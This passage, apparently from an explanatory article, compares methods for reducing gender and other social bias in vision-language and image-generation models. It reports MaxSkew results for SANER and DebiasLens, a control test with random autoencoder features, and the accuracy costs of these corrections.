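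The paper also tested image generation by correcting the text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 2.1. When its results are converted into shares, the more common gender fell from 84% to 78% of the pictures on average across 34 occupations. For the five most skewed occupations, where people labelled the pictures instead of BLIP-2, it fell from 91% to 70%. When prompts named a gender, the generator followed it about as often as before (74.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% before the correction). However, a CLIP-based score of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 32.8 to 24.2.

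### New queries and new tasks

A method can do well on the words it trained with and poorly on others. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* gives gender MaxSkew on FairFace for several kinds of query, all with the ViT-B/16 model:

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Learned prompt words | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
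| Biased-prompts | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DebiasLens, text only | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

The learned words were trained on adjectives such as "smart" and "criminal". They nearly halved the skew for adjectives but hardly changed it for occupations or activities. SANER, a 2025 method, reduced the skew for all three by more than half. It trains an extra layer that removes gender information only from queries that don't mention gender, so a search for "mother" can still work normally.

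How well debiasing works also depends on the task. The formula that cut skew in Flickr30K searches by 42% made little difference to classification on FACET. For the class with the largest gender gap, the difference in how often CLIP labelled men and women correctly fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 percentage points.

DebiasLens, the February 2026 method in the table, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to one social group and switches them off. Correcting both encoders independently gave a worse MaxSkew for adjectives (0.111) than correcting only the text encoder (0.071).

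In its control test, switching off random features reduced gender bias almost as much as switching off the gender features. With corrections applied to the image encoder, gender MaxSkew was 0.141 for random features and 0.139 for gender features, so most of the reduction must come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. The age and race features did have specific effects. Switching off the age features reduced age MaxSkew to 0.832, compared with 0.958 for random ones.

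DebiasLens reduced differences between answers about men and women by 40–50% in InternVL2, a language model that accepts images, but the model's average score on general tests fell by 4 to 10 points. This tests the encoder's influence more directly than comparing ten finished models, because it changes the features inside one model and measures the answers again. The result indicates that what an encoder represents can affect a language model's bias, but the control test does not establish whether the gender features themselves are responsible.
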